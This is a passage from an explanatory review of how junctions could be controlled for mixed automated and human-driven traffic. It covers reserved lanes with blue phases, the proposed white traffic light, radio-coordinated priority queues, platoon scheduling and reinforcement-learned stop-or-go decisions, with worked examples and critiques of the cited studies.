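Much of the past decade's research has focused on setting the traffic lights and the automated vehicles' speeds together, according to *Teaching Cars to Drive* (2025). In one common approach, an upper-level program sets the signal phases and a lower-level one fits the automated vehicles' trajectories to them. The computation becomes harder as more vehicles approach the junction.

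## Signal phases designed for mixed traffic

Hybrid AIM keeps the ordinary signal programme and lets automated vehicles use the gaps in it. Other researchers add a new kind of phase. Only automated vehicles may use the junction during a blue phase, which lasts a few seconds at a time, while in a white phase they lead groups of human drivers across.

### The blue phase

In *Blue Phase*, Rey and Levin give automated vehicles their own lanes so they do not get stuck behind human-driven cars at a red light. Automated vehicles may also use the ordinary lanes, but there they must behave like human-driven cars. No vehicle can move from one kind of lane to the other.

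The junction switches between two kinds of phase, each ten seconds long. In a green phase, only the ordinary lanes move, under a conventional light. In a blue phase, only the reserved lanes move, and the intersection manager schedules each automated vehicle through the collision points, as in the AIM* protocol. Because the two kinds of lane never move together, the manager can schedule automated vehicles without allowing for human drivers. However, vehicles in the reserved lanes must wait through every green phase, even when Hybrid AIM would let an automated car cross safely.

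The scheduling program's goal also changes. The earlier version minimised the sum of exit times for all vehicles, while the blue-phase version maximises the weighted number of vehicles that clear the junction within ten seconds, with weights that depend on the queues. Each vehicle has a variable that is 1 if it clears the junction in that time and 0 if it does not. The variable can be 1 only if it is also 1 for every vehicle ahead in the same lane.

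Green phases need a separate program because the manager has no data on which way each human driver will turn, only the length of each queue and the average share of drivers who turn left or right. Drivers turning left must wait for a gap in the traffic going straight or turning right, so the model gives left turns only the capacity that the conflicting streams leave unused. A left-turning driver who finds no gap also blocks everyone behind in the lane. If only 60% of the drivers making one movement can leave, the model therefore lets only 60% of the drivers making any other movement from that lane leave.

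### Choosing the next phase by pressure

The manager chooses between green and blue by comparing queues on both sides of the junction. Each lane i has a weight

wᵢ = xᵢ − Σⱼ pᵢⱼ xⱼ

where xᵢ is the number of vehicles waiting in the lane, pᵢⱼ the share of them that will continue into lane j, and xⱼ the queue already waiting in lane j. Suppose ten vehicles are waiting in a lane. Eight of them will go straight on into a lane with a queue of five, one will turn right into an empty lane, and one will turn left into a lane with a queue of ten. The weight is 10 − (0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 10), or 5. A long queue raises the weight, and congestion further on lowers it.

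The *pressure* of a phase is

Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ

where yᵢ is the number of vehicles that the phase would let out of lane i. Every ten seconds, the manager finds the best green phase and the best blue phase and runs the one with the higher pressure. Each junction needs data only on its own queues and those on the roads leading away from it.

The choice can be close, as the earlier example with 23 waiting vehicles shows. Rey and Levin assume that the ordinary and reserved lanes have the same queues and that the roads beyond the junction are empty, so each lane's weight equals its queue.

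| Approach | Vehicles waiting | Green phase moves | Pressure | Blue phase moves | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 10 | 5 | 50 | 2 | 20 |
| West | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| North | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| East | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 21 |
| Total | 23 | 5 | 50 | 9 | 55 |

The blue phase moves 80% more vehicles than the green phase but has only 10% more pressure, because most of its vehicles come from the shorter queues. If every queue in the reserved lanes were a tenth shorter, the blue phase's pressure would drop to 49.5 and the junction would run the green phase.

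Left turns are part of the reason the green phase performs poorly. One driver in ten on each approach wants to turn left, and heavy traffic from the south leaves no gap for left-turning drivers from the north, who would block their lane. If these drivers turned right instead, the green phase could also serve both vehicles from the north, which would raise its pressure to 54. A separate left-turn lane would probably have a similar effect.

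### What the stability proof covers

Rey and Levin prove that the pressure rule is *stable*, meaning that the average number of vehicles waiting in the network stays below some finite limit however long the traffic lasts. This holds for all demand in the *stability region*, the set of demands that some sequence of green and blue phases could serve with capacity to spare. In this sense the rule maximises throughput, because if it cannot keep up with the traffic, no other way of choosing between the same phases can, except possibly at the edge of the region.

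The proof follows the sum of the squared queue lengths. Moving a vehicle from a queue of ten into a queue of five changes this sum from 100 + 25 to 81 + 36, so it drops by 8. Moving a vehicle into a longer queue would raise it. A phase with high pressure therefore lowers the sum quickly, and Rey and Levin show that under their rule

E[Σ xᵢ(t + Δt)² − Σ xᵢ(t)²] ≤ K′ − ε Σ xᵢ(t)

E is the expected value given the queues at time t, Δt is the ten-second period, and K′ and ε are positive constants. When the total queue exceeds K′/ε, the right-hand side is negative, so the sum of squares shrinks on average and the queues cannot grow without bound.

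The theorem takes the reserved lanes as given and doesn't show that reserving them is a good idea. A road with only ordinary lanes may well serve more traffic. The theorem also treats queues as taking up no room, but a real queue can reach back into the previous junction. Rey and Levin acknowledge that accounting for the length of the road could undermine stability.

They extend the theorem to junctions that run only green or only blue phases. Taken literally, the extension fails for mixed traffic in separate lanes, because a junction with only blue phases would never serve the ordinary lanes. It makes sense if all traffic uses the kind of lane that has a phase.

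Limited queues do not guarantee short waits, because the rule can run phases in any order and has no maximum cycle length. Rey and Levin concede that this may be unacceptable in practice. The rule can also waste time. If the queues beyond the junction are at least as long as those in front of it, every weight is zero or negative, and the rule may let no vehicles through even though some are waiting.

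### Experiments on a network of 25 junctions

Rey and Levin simulated a five-by-five grid of junctions, with one ordinary and one reserved lane on each approach. Vehicles entered the network for half an hour at rates of 4,000 to 10,000 per hour and travelled between random points on its edge. Each simulation ran until the last vehicle had arrived. For comparison, they simulated the same grid with only ordinary lanes, where all vehicles behaved like human-driven ones and the same pressure rule chose among green phases. They ran each setting 40 times.

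When fewer than half the vehicles were automated, the reserved lanes and blue phases increased total travel time, even in heavy traffic. When more than half were automated, they reduced it at traffic volumes of 8,000 vehicles per hour or more. The largest gain came at 10,000 vehicles per hour with 70% of vehicles automated, where the average trip took about half as long as in the comparison. The gain shrank above 70%. The simulation sent all automated vehicles to the reserved lanes, so half the lanes were empty when every vehicle was automated.

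The average combines two groups with different results. At 4,000 vehicles per hour, human drivers and automated vehicles had similar travel times. Between 5,000 and 7,000, human drivers' trips grew much longer while automated vehicles lost little time. At 10,000 vehicles per hour and an automated share of 60% or more, both groups had shorter trips than the average vehicle in the comparison. Human drivers therefore benefited only when ordinary signals would have been badly overloaded.

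Lost time affects these results a good deal. As in the example with 23 vehicles, only green periods lose 2 of their 10 seconds, even when the same movements stay green. This loss, a fifth of all green time, is about the same as that of the signal with separate left-turn phases in the first example (20 seconds out of 90), but twice that of the two-phase signal. In a test with 7,000 vehicles per hour, total travel time rose more than proportionally as the loss increased from 0 to 2 and then 4 seconds. With no lost time, human drivers and automated vehicles had similar travel times at shares between 50 and 70%.

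Rey and Levin also tested larger safety buffers, increasing the 2.0 seconds for which a vehicle holds a collision point by 25% and then by 50%, again with 7,000 vehicles per hour. Travel times rose wherever at least half the vehicles were automated. The blue phase had only roughly matched the comparison at this traffic level, so the larger buffers made it the worse choice. With the 50% increase and an automated share of at least 70%, human drivers had shorter trips than automated vehicles.

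Some waits were long. With 7,000 vehicles per hour and an automated share of 20%, some junctions averaged up to about 70 green periods in a row, so the reserved lanes stood still for nearly 12 minutes. At shares of 50% and 80%, most runs of green lasted no more than 100 seconds. Most runs of blue were also that short, but some kept every human driver at a red light for up to 5 minutes. The model has no pedestrians. A person needs 24 seconds to cross 60 feet, including the walk signal, which is longer than two of the model's periods.

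Both programs run fast enough to be practical, at least with one reserved lane per approach. On an ordinary computer, they took a few milliseconds per junction when half the vehicles were automated. Each junction has its own calculation, so adding junctions does not make any single calculation harder.

### When to reserve a lane

The 50% threshold partly reflects the two-lane roads in the simulation. Suppose 1,000 vehicles per hour approach on two lanes, 500 in each. If 20% of them are automated and the city reserves one lane for them, that lane carries 200 vehicles and the other carries 800, which is 60% more than before. The two lanes carry equal loads when 50% of vehicles are automated. On a three-lane approach, the loads are equal at one third, so a wider road could probably reserve a lane at a lower automated share. Once the share is high enough, the city can reserve an existing lane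 instead of building a new one.

Reserved lanes can also work without a new phase. *Shared-phase-dedicated-lane based intersection control with mixed traffic* (2021) combines them with conventional signal timing and plans the speeds at which automated vehicles approach. Automated vehicles turning left share a lane with those going straight, so the junction needs fewer reserved lanes than if each movement had its own. Automated vehicles are kept separate because human drivers' behaviour is hard to predict, and in a mixed lane this uncertainty also affects the automated vehicles behind them.

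### The white phase

The white phase, introduced by researchers at North Carolina State University in 2020, adds a fourth, white light to the traffic signal and needs no reserved lanes. While the white light is on, human drivers follow the car in front of them, going and stopping when it does. Automated vehicles coordinate by radio when each one crosses, and each leads the human-driven cars behind it.

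Their first model worked out the signal timings and the vehicles' movements together. In simulations it cut total delay by 19.6% to 96.2% compared with a fully actuated signal, but it took too long to solve in real time. Niroumand, Hajibabai and Hajbabaie (2022), in *White Phase Intersection Control through Distributed Coordination*, therefore split the computation among the vehicles. Each automated vehicle plans its own trajectory, shares it, and revises it based on the others' plans. This repeats until the vehicles agree on their trajectories and the signal timings. *Proposed white lights would assist self driving traffic* (2023), an article from the American Society of Civil Engineers, describes the test of this system as small-scale and run in a computer traffic simulator.

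The light turns white when enough of the approaching vehicles are automated. A later version of the model selects white or green as part of the optimisation, so it doesn't need a fixed threshold. Green is the better choice when few of the vehicles are automated.

The figures from earlier sections give a rough estimate of the possible gain. Suppose groups from two crossing roads take turns, and each group is one automated car leading two human-driven ones, with 1.9 seconds between cars. The last car reaches the collision area 3.8 seconds after the first and clears it 0.67 seconds later. With a buffer of 1.0 second for the human driver at the back and 0.2 seconds for the automated car leading the next group, that group can arrive 5.67 seconds after the first group did. Three vehicles every 5.67 seconds is about 1,900 per hour, as many as a single lane carries with a permanent green light. The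 two-phase signal in the first section sent 1,689 vehicles per hour through the same kind of point, and the signal with left-turn phases sent 1,478.

The gain depends heavily on the driver at the back. With a buffer of 2 seconds instead of 1, three vehicles pass every 6.67 seconds, or about 1,620 per hour, which is fewer than with the two-phase signal.

Groups also grow longer as the automated share falls. If vehicles arrive in random order and p is the automated share, each automated vehicle has on average

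(1 − p) / p

human-driven ones behind it. That is one at a share of 50%, 2.3 at 30% and nine at 10%. A group of ten takes about 18 seconds to pass, so cross traffic waits roughly as long as it would for a short green phase. The last driver's timing then depends on the reactions of eight other people, which calls for a larger buffer.

### Adding pedestrians

Niroumand, Hajibabai and Hajbabaie extended the model to pedestrians in 2024. NC State's *New Traffic Signal Would Improve Travel Time for Both Pedestrians and Vehicles* summarises the work. The program chooses between white and green for vehicles and decides when to show walk and don't walk to pedestrians. It plans only a limited time ahead to keep the problem small, and recalculates as vehicles and pedestrians arrive to account for any it did not expect.

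In simulations of a single junction, raising the share of automated vehicles reduced average delay by up to 27%. Pedestrians, human drivers and automated vehicles all waited less as the share rose, and delays were shortest when every vehicle was automated. The white phase itself reduced average delay by up to 14.7%.

The 27% is the effect of having more automated vehicles, and the 14.7% is the effect of adding the white phase. Both are maximums, possibly from different traffic conditions, so the difference between them means little. Delay is lowest when all vehicles are automated, but then there are no human drivers to read the white light. The 14.7% figure is more relevant to a city deciding whether to install the extra lamp.

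### What the white light asks of drivers

The white-phase model assumes that every human-driven car is connected, meaning that it reports its movements by radio. Most cars on the road today could not take part in the white phase as modelled, whereas Hybrid AIM needs only detectors.

In the example with groups of three, suppose an older car without a radio joins the back of a group and isn't in the schedule. It reaches the collision area 5.7 seconds after the leader, almost exactly when the next group arrives from the crossing road. The automated car leading that group would have to notice it and brake, and the vehicles behind would also miss their scheduled times. Roadside detectors could help, but the white phase would then depend on accurate counts, as Hybrid AIM does.

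The model also assumes that drivers always follow the vehicle immediately in front of them, so the simulated delays show what the white light could achieve with full compliance. Real drivers would never have seen a white traffic light for cars, and some would hesitate. Even a cautious mistake reduces capacity, because a driver who stops at the white light separates themselves and everyone behind them from the group.

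White already has other meanings at junctions. In the United States the walking figure on pedestrian signals is white, and many cities use white signals for trams. Researchers could use a driving simulator to safely measure how many people misread the new light and how quickly they learn it.

A human driver at the front of a lane has no car to follow during a white phase. This will happen often, because at an automated share of 30% the first vehicle to arrive in a lane is human-driven 70% of the time. The controller could show green until the human drivers at the front have gone and an automated vehicle leads the lane. But if vehicles arrive at random and half are automated, an intersection with four single-lane approaches has an automated vehicle at the front of every lane only about 6% of the time. The controller would then have to show green most of the time, or show green on some approaches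 and white on others.

A driver can also lose the car ahead during the crossing. The leader may turn left while the driver behind wants to go straight, and the straight path may not be clear. Lanes with only one permitted direction would prevent this, but Sharon and Stone found that strict turning rules reduce capacity. A driver who falls a few seconds behind has a similar problem, since the gap ahead may be reserved for a group from the crossing road. The light would have to turn red in time to stop that driver, or the other group would have to wait.

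### Reports that a white light is coming

Newspapers and websites in several countries reported on the white light in the autumn of 2026, sometimes as if cities were about to install it. Aumont (2026) asks in the headline of *Ni rouge, ni jaune, ni vert* what the white colour on the "new" lights means, though the summary says only that researchers are working on it. Yeni Akit's *Trafik ışıklarına yeni bir renk geliyor* (2026) announces that a new colour is coming to traffic lights and could cut delays by up to 90%. It links the plan to Ukraine but says it is unclear when and how the light would be introduced there. In Norway, Johnsen's *Vil innføre nytt trafikklys* (2026) presents the light as something people want to introduce.

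The 90% figure is near the top of the range for the first model, which the researchers could not solve in real time. It is more than six times the white phase's best result in the version with pedestrians.

The researchers have been much more cautious. In the 2024 announcement, NC State said they knew governments would not adopt such technologies in the immediate future. Their next step was a physical testbed with vehicles small enough to hold in one hand, which would reveal practical problems without the cost and danger of full-sized cars. In an earlier release, NC State suggested ports for a pilot project, because they have heavy commercial traffic and commercial vehicles seem to be adopting automation faster. It also said parts of the idea would need only minor changes to junctions and existing automated vehicles. Traffic Technology Today's *In depth analysis the fourth white traffic light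 concept* asked the researchers what others could learn from the idea even if it is never fully adopted.

A port would also avoid some of the legal difficulty, because the operator can train every driver and set the rules on private ground. On a public road, the law would first have to define what the white light requires and who is at fault when a driver follows the car ahead into a collision.

### A finer sequence with ordinary lights

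A controller can decide the crossing order vehicle by vehicle without adding a new signal colour, as in the scheme by Ghosh and Parisini from the previous section. Human drivers see only familiar signals, and their cars don't need a radio.

This approach is limited by the time a traffic light takes to change. A single human-driven car scheduled between two streams of cross traffic uses about 7.1 seconds of junction time, a 1.9-second headway plus the 5.2-second changeover from the first section. Ten human-driven cars in a row need only 2.4 seconds each because they share one changeover. An efficient order will therefore group human drivers together and fit automated vehicles around them. When few vehicles are automated, it will look much like a well-run actuated signal.

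## Mixed crossings without traffic lights

Removing the lights from a junction eliminates changeovers and waiting at red while nobody is crossing, but human drivers then need another way to know when to go. Some researchers display instructions on a screen in the car. Others let human drivers cross as they like and plan the automated vehicles around them, or use the automated vehicle at the front of a queue to hold back the vehicles behind it.

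### Giving human drivers a place in the schedule

*Node Reservation Intersection Control Management* (Ozioko, 2021) describes a method that reserves the points where paths cross, for both automated and human-driven vehicles. The controller estimates how human drivers will behave and plans the flow in short time steps. Automated vehicles get instructions by radio, while human drivers act on what they see. Ozioko simulated the method with several mixtures of vehicles, alongside traffic lights and a rule under which cars only keep a safe distance. Reservations gave high throughput with little delay and braking. Ozioko nevertheless considers mixed traffic most suitable for roads with few vehicles and low speeds.

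A driver who relies on sight alone can't follow a precise timetable. In *Unsignalized Intersection Management Strategy for Mixed Autonomy Traffic Streams*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2022) therefore give every car a radio, and every human-driven car a screen that displays the manager's instructions. Drivers send their intended route in advance and keep to it. They steer, accelerate and brake themselves, unlike drivers with SemiAIM, who hand over speed control for the crossing.

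The manager numbers the cars in order of arrival. In each control cycle it gives at most one car permission to enter, and it considers only the front car in each lane because cars cannot overtake. The conditions for permission depend on whether the car is automated or human-driven.

- **Human-driven car:** its path must not conflict with that of any car that already has permission and has not yet cleared the conflict area. It must not conflict with any waiting car that arrived earlier either.
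- **Automated car:** its path may conflict with that of one car that already has permission, but not with any waiting car that arrived earlier.

An automated car can deal with that one conflict by timing its arrival. Rearranged slightly, the condition is

T₂ + t₂ ≥ T₁ + t₁ + h

where T₁ and T₂ are the times at which the first and second car enter the junction, t₁ and t₂ the times they need from the stop line to the collision point, and h the minimum time between their arrivals there. Suppose the first car needs 2 seconds to reach the point, the second needs 1 second, and h is 1.5 seconds. The second car must then enter at least 2.5 seconds after the first. To keep this gap, the automated car behaves as if the other car were ahead of it in its own lane, at the same distance from the collision point, and follows that imaginary car. The following time differs between vehicle types.

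### Six cars and one waiting driver

Zhou and colleagues simulated six cars at a four-way junction with one lane in each direction. The next table relabels the cars A to F in order of priority.

| Car | Driver | Comes from | Movement | May enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Human | East | Right turn | At once |
| B | Automated | West | Left turn | At once, behind A |
| C | Automated | South | Straight on | When A has passed |
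| D | Human | North | Left turn | When C has passed |
| E | Automated | East | Straight on | When C has passed, behind D |
| F | Automated | West | Straight on | When C has passed, behind D |

Cars A, B and C all leave by the northern exit. Car B conflicts only with A, so it can enter behind A. Car C conflicts with both and has to wait until A is through. Car D's left turn crosses the paths of B and C, so its driver has to stop at the line until both have gone.

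D also held up the automated cars. Without D, E could have followed C once B was through, because C would have been its only conflict. D arrived before E and their paths cross, so E had to wait until D had permission. F waited for the same reason. If D had been automated, it could have entered behind C as soon as B had passed.

Suppose a driver stopped in this way needs 1 second to react to the screen and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, and the collision area begins 10 metres beyond the stop line. The car reaches the area 4.2 seconds after getting permission and clears it about 1.1 seconds later. The total is 5.3 seconds before any safety buffer, compared with 7.1 seconds for a single human driver between two streams at a traffic light. The screen saves time, but most of the loss comes from starting from a standstill, which the screen does not prevent.

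The manager must also cope with a car that has permission but doesn't move. It marks a car as abnormal if the crossing takes longer than

A / v + σ

where A is the length of the entry area before the junction, v the speed limit and σ an extra allowance. It then takes the car out of the queue and gives the others in its lane the lowest priority, so that traffic from the other roads can continue. The entry area has to be long enough for a comfortable stop. At the simulated limit of 13.8 metres per second and the customary braking rate, that is about 31 metres, and A / v is only 2.3 seconds. If the clock starts when the driver gets permission, σ has to be several seconds, or the manager will mark ordinary drivers as breakdowns.

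### Travel times with priority queues

Zhou and colleagues compared their method with Hybrid AIM, with an actuated signal that ends a green once the accumulated delay on the lane has cleared, and with a method in which vehicles work out an order among themselves. They tested traffic levels of about 1,000, 1,300 and 1,600 vehicles per hour, with half the vehicles automated, and used the results from 15 minutes of traffic.

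According to their results, the priority queues cut average travel time by 22% to 65% compared with the signal and Hybrid AIM, depending on the flow. Their conclusion gives the range as 5% to 65%, with no explanation for the difference. Travel times were similar to those under the vehicles' own ordering at the two lower traffic levels and up to 34% shorter at the highest.

The heaviest traffic works out to 400 vehicles per hour in each entry lane. The signal with separate left-turn phases in the first section's example could carry about 370 per lane. If the simulated signals had a similar limit, they were overloaded, and some of the largest gains would come from queues that kept growing at the signals. At the lowest level, 250 per lane, an ordinary signal should handle the traffic.

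Hybrid AIM works with ordinary human-driven cars and roadside detectors, whereas the priority queues need a radio and a screen in each car and a driver who follows instructions. The simulated drivers always did as instructed, and messages were never late or lost. Zhou and colleagues list delayed or lost messages and pedestrians as problems to solve before deployment.

The method needs little computing power because the work in each cycle grows only in proportion to the number of vehicles. Zhou and colleagues also simulated a real three-way junction in Shanghai's test zone for connected vehicles, using software that models vehicle dynamics and sensors. All 30 simulated cars crossed within 60 seconds without a conflict. This simulation is more realistic than a simple traffic simulator, but it has no real drivers. The one-tenth-scale cars mentioned earlier were real vehicles, but all of them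 drove themselves.

### Leaving the uncooperative vehicles alone

Most drivers will not have such a screen for years. Yang and Shen (2022), in *Distributed Scheduling at Non-Signalized Intersections with Mixed Cooperative and Non-Cooperative Vehicles*, plan for vehicles that neither take instructions nor share their intentions. The term *non-cooperative* includes both human-driven vehicles and unconnected automated ones. The cooperative vehicles coordinate by radio, without an intersection manager, and adapt to the non-cooperative ones.

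Cooperative cars first settle the order among themselves while they are still far from the intersection. Every two seconds, each car collects the positions of nearby cooperative cars and solves a small optimisation problem to find the order in which a group of up to six cars would drop back the least in total. If that order puts the car further back, it slows down, but never to more than 1 metre per second below its top speed of 20. Different cars solve slightly different problems, but Yang and Shen prove that they eventually agree on one order if the road is long enough.

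As with batches, the saving comes from letting cars from the same road go one after another. The simulated cars are 5 metres long, the crossing area is 5 metres across, and a further 9.3 metres allows for delays in communication and decisions. Two cars from the same road must therefore be 14.3 metres apart, measured from front to front, and two cars from different roads 19.3 metres. At 20 metres per second, these distances take 0.72 and 0.97 seconds to cover. Four cars that alternate between two roads need 2.9 seconds from the first to the last, while two pairs, each from one road, need 2.4 seconds.

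These figures also show why reordering helps more in heavy traffic. With three equally busy roads and cars in random order, two out of three cars follow one from a different road. The average gap is then 0.88 seconds, which allows about 1.13 cars per second. In the simulations, reordering made little difference at 0.6 cars per second, about half this limit, but helped a great deal at 1.0, close to the limit. A longer approach improved the result in dense traffic, because a car driving only 1 metre per second slower needs 600 metres of road to drop back by about 30 metres.

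### The last 200 metres

Non-cooperative vehicles enter the calculation only in the last 200 metres. Using its latest data on each one, a cooperative car allows for every movement within that vehicle's physical limits. A human-driven car 80 metres away at 10 metres per second might arrive after 4.8 seconds if it accelerates like the simulated cars, after 8 seconds at a steady speed, or not at all if it stops. The cooperative car then chooses the speed and position that give the best result in the worst of these cases.

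Vehicles from different roads may never be in the crossing area at the same time, so each vehicle locks the whole area instead of single collision points. A cooperative car must also stay far enough behind the previous cooperative car in the order, even if both brake and then accelerate again.

A car commits itself when it can no longer stop before the junction, which is the case when

v² / (2b) > distance to the junction

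with v its speed and b its maximum braking rate. At 20 metres per second and a braking rate of 4 metres per second squared, this happens 50 metres before the crossing area. From there the car accelerates as hard as it can and makes no further adjustments. Fine adjustments would gain it very little at that stage, and the cars behind can plan better when they know exactly what it will do.

Yang and Shen compared this policy with their earlier one, which treated every other vehicle as non-cooperative, running 1,000 simulations for each setting. At every level of non-cooperative traffic, cooperative vehicles lost less time under the new policy and more of them got through.

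The loss is measured as how far a car ends up behind an imaginary one that met no junction. A car that is 30 metres behind and driving at 14 metres per second instead of 20 will lose another 6 metres while it accelerates at 3 metres per second squared. Its total loss is 36 metres, or 1.8 seconds at full speed.

This measure counts only cooperative vehicles, so the results do not include delays to human drivers. The simulated non-cooperative vehicles also arrived at fixed intervals, which would vary in real traffic.

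The small crossing area matters more. With a junction 21 metres across, two cars from different roads would need 35.3 metres between them, or 1.77 seconds. If cars crossed in random order, the three roads could then send only about 0.7 cars per second through, so the traffic level of 1.0 at which reordering helped would overload the junction. Larger groups from each road would recover some of the lost capacity, but the cars would need much more than 600 metres to form them.

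### Predicting the driver in a platoon

In the doctoral thesis *Optimal Coordination Methods for Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (Chalmers University of Technology), Faris (2025) uses automated vehicles to control the human drivers behind them. This is the same idea as the white phase, but without a traffic light. An automated car and the human-driven cars that follow it form a platoon, and the intersection manager schedules platoons instead of single vehicles. Cameras and other roadside sensors measure the position and speed of the human-driven cars, so those cars need no radio.

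Faris predicts each human driver with a very simple rule.

- If the car is not braking, it will keep its present speed.
- If it is braking, it will brake as hard as it can.

If a driver brakes at all, the rule assumes the car will brake as hard as it can until it stops. Suppose the last car in a platoon is travelling at 12 metres per second and has 30 metres left to clear the junction. The manager predicts that it will be out in 2.5 seconds. If the driver touches the brake and the maximum braking rate is 4 metres per second squared, the manager now predicts that the car will stop after 18 metres, still inside the junction, and the crossing platoon has to hold back. The driver may release the brake a moment later, and the manager then predicts a steady speed again.

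The rule does not account for future braking. A driver who slows down halfway across stays in the junction longer than the manager planned, and only the minimum distance between platoons and quick replanning protect the next platoon.

As in Yang and Shen's method, the whole centre of the junction is a single zone. Faris gives the reason that nobody can be sure which way a human driver will turn. If platoon 1 crosses before platoon 2, then

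p₁ − l₁ ≥ p₂ + d

where p₁ and p₂ are the positions of the two leading cars along their own paths, measured from the centre of the junction, l₁ is the length of the first platoon, and d a minimum distance. The condition applies from the moment the first platoon enters the zone until the second has left it. The program can accept a plan that falls short of it, at a cost, because otherwise it might find no plan at all.

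Suppose one human-driven car follows 20 metres behind the leader of the first platoon, and d is 10 metres. When that leader is 15 metres past the centre, the last car is 5 metres short of it, and the leader of the second platoon must be at least 15 metres away. The two leaders must therefore stay at least 30 metres apart to meet the condition, or 2.5 seconds at 12 metres per second. If the human driver falls back another 10 metres, the second platoon must do the same.

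An automated vehicle always gives way to a human driver who arrives alone or at the front of a lane, since nobody can control that driver's speed.

### Changing the order as drivers change their minds

A human driver who slows down can turn a good crossing order into a bad one. Solving the whole optimisation again at every step would take too long, because it involves the same either-or choices as the conflict-point model, plus more for every time step. Faris therefore has the manager look for pairs of platoons whose planned gap is about to become too small. If the problem persists for several steps, the manager scores the current order and the order with that pair swapped, and keeps the one with the lower score. The score combines the automated cars' deviation from their desired speed with their acceleration and braking. The order is final once a platoon reaches the junction.

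In one test, three platoons approached a junction while a human-driven car arrived alone from the fourth road. First come, first served had a total cost 28% higher than the swapping method, and sorting the platoons at every step by their estimated arrival time had 2.6 times the total cost of swapping. The full optimisation changed the order 14 times within ten seconds. Swapping reached the same final order with two changes and a slightly lower total cost, and was 280 times as fast in the slowest step.

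Faris also tested a faster version that estimates the two costs instead of calculating them exactly. The next table shows averages over ten simulations for each share of automated vehicles, with human drivers starting from different positions. Speeds and braking energy are for the automated cars only. In the simulations Faris plots, three of the six vehicles are automated at the medium share and two at the low share.

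| Automated share | Speed, first come, first served | Speed, swapping | Braking energy, first come, first served | Braking energy, swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16.4 m/s | 17.6 m/s | 1,769 J | 1,536 J |
| Medium | 12.3 m/s | 16.6 m/s | 2,125 J | 1,539 J |
| Low | 10.5 m/s | 14.0 m/s | 2,841 J | 2,307 J |

Swapping increased average speed by only 7% when the share of automated cars was high, but by about a third at the other two shares. Arrival order therefore seems to work less well when more cars have human drivers, perhaps because those cars change speed after they arrive. Even with swapping, automated cars were about a fifth slower at the low share than at the high one. The order also changed back and forth more often at the low share, because the manager had to react to more human drivers.

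The simulated human drivers tried to reach a preferred speed or keep a distance from the car in front, with random variation, instead of following the manager's prediction rule. The manager's predictions were therefore often slightly wrong, as they would be on a road, which makes the test more convincing than if the drivers had behaved exactly as predicted. But six vehicles are too few to measure throughput, and the model includes no pedestrians or cyclists.

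A simpler case in the thesis shows a possible danger. An automated car and a human-driven car approach a junction on crossing roads, and the automated car initially plans to go second. If the human driver slows down so much that waiting is no longer worthwhile, the automated car changes its plan and goes first. The program then stops applying the condition that prevents a collision with the human-driven car. A driver who slowed down to look for a street sign might speed up again at that moment. A real system would need to keep checking for a possible collision until one of the cars had cleared the junction.

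### Lanes with a human driver at the front

The constraints in Faris's program cover pairs of vehicles in which at least one is automated or follows an automated leader. If human drivers lead the queues on two crossing lanes, they have to work out the right of way themselves. With vehicles in random order, this happens for any two crossing lanes 25% of the time when half the vehicles are automated, and 64% of the time when 20% are.

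On roads with several lanes, an automated car could move in front of the human drivers. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimized Control Method for Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, call a platoon controllable if an automated vehicle leads it, and uncontrollable if it consists only of human-driven vehicles. When a platoon has two automated cars and the next lane has an uncontrollable platoon, one of the two cars can change lanes to lead the uncontrollable platoon, but only if the gaps are large enough and the first platoon stays controllable.

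After the lane changes, the program chooses the leaders' speeds. It first minimises the number of collision points where vehicles get in each other's way, then the average delay. Where a controllable and an uncontrollable platoon meet, the human drivers may still cut through the controllable one. Shen and colleagues present only the model and leave simulations to later work. The method would help most when a medium share of vehicles is automated, because at low shares few platoons have a second automated car to spare.

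### Learned decisions to stop or go

Programs of this kind need a rule for predicting drivers, and the rule can be wrong. In *reinforcement learning*, a computer instead learns by trying out actions many times in a simulator and receiving rewards and penalties. In *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments*, Sekar and Nezamoddini (2025) used this method to time traffic lights at a simulated four-way junction, cutting average delay by 24.1% compared with conventional methods. Without lights, the automated vehicles have to make the decisions themselves.

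In *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fan (2025) trained automated vehicles on a simulated network of 14 junctions. An automated vehicle follows the car in front like a normal driver until it is 30 metres from a junction without lights. There it repeatedly chooses whether to stop or go, based on the queue length and delay in each lane and whether a vehicle is in the conflict zone. If it stops at the front of its lane, every vehicle behind it has to stop too, as at a red light.

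This only works if an automated car is at the front. When 20% of cars are automated, an average of four human drivers arrive in a lane before the next automated car, by the formula given for the white phase. Fan's scheme relies on those drivers to judge for themselves whether to stop.

The 30-metre zone is also short. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour needs about 32 metres to stop at the customary braking rate, so it would have to brake harder to stop within the zone.

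The reward for going and the penalty for stopping both increase with the delay in the lane, so the cars learn to give priority to the lanes that have waited longest. A collision is supposed to lower the reward, but in Fan's printed formula it would raise it, because the penalty and the factor that multiplies it are both negative. This is probably a misprint, since a program that rewarded collisions would be unlikely to reduce them, but anyone who repeats the experiment would need to correct the sign.

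### Collisions after training

Fan trained the cars for 1,000 episodes in every setting and then ran 100 test simulations of 1,000 seconds each. The remaining junctions had fixed-time signals. The next table shows the percentage of vehicles involved in at least one collision when the network had 7,897 vehicles.

| Automated share | 12 junctions without lights, 2 with | 8 without, 6 with | 4 without, 10 with | Baseline |
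|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.58 | 1.48 | 3.14 | 6.89 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 1.95 | 3.39 | 4.43 |
| 60% | 0.88 | 0.63 | 2.48 | 3.92 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 2.82 |

Collisions occurred in every setting. Even at the lowest rate, about 0.6%, some 47 vehicles crashed in less than 17 minutes. In the baseline at a share of 20%, 544 vehicles crashed. These rates are far higher than in real traffic, so only the differences between settings are informative.

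Fan concludes that learned control at junctions without lights is safer than conventional signals. In support of this, most settings with more junctions under learned control had fewer collisions. But ten signalised junctions should not produce so many crashes, because signals keep crossing streams apart. Left turns may account for many of them. When Fan replaced all left turns with straight-ahead movements, the collision rate in the network with ten signals fell from 3.39% to 1.39% at a share of 40%, and from 2.48% to 0.93% at 60%. Signals with a separate left-turn phase might have closed much of the gap to the learned policy.

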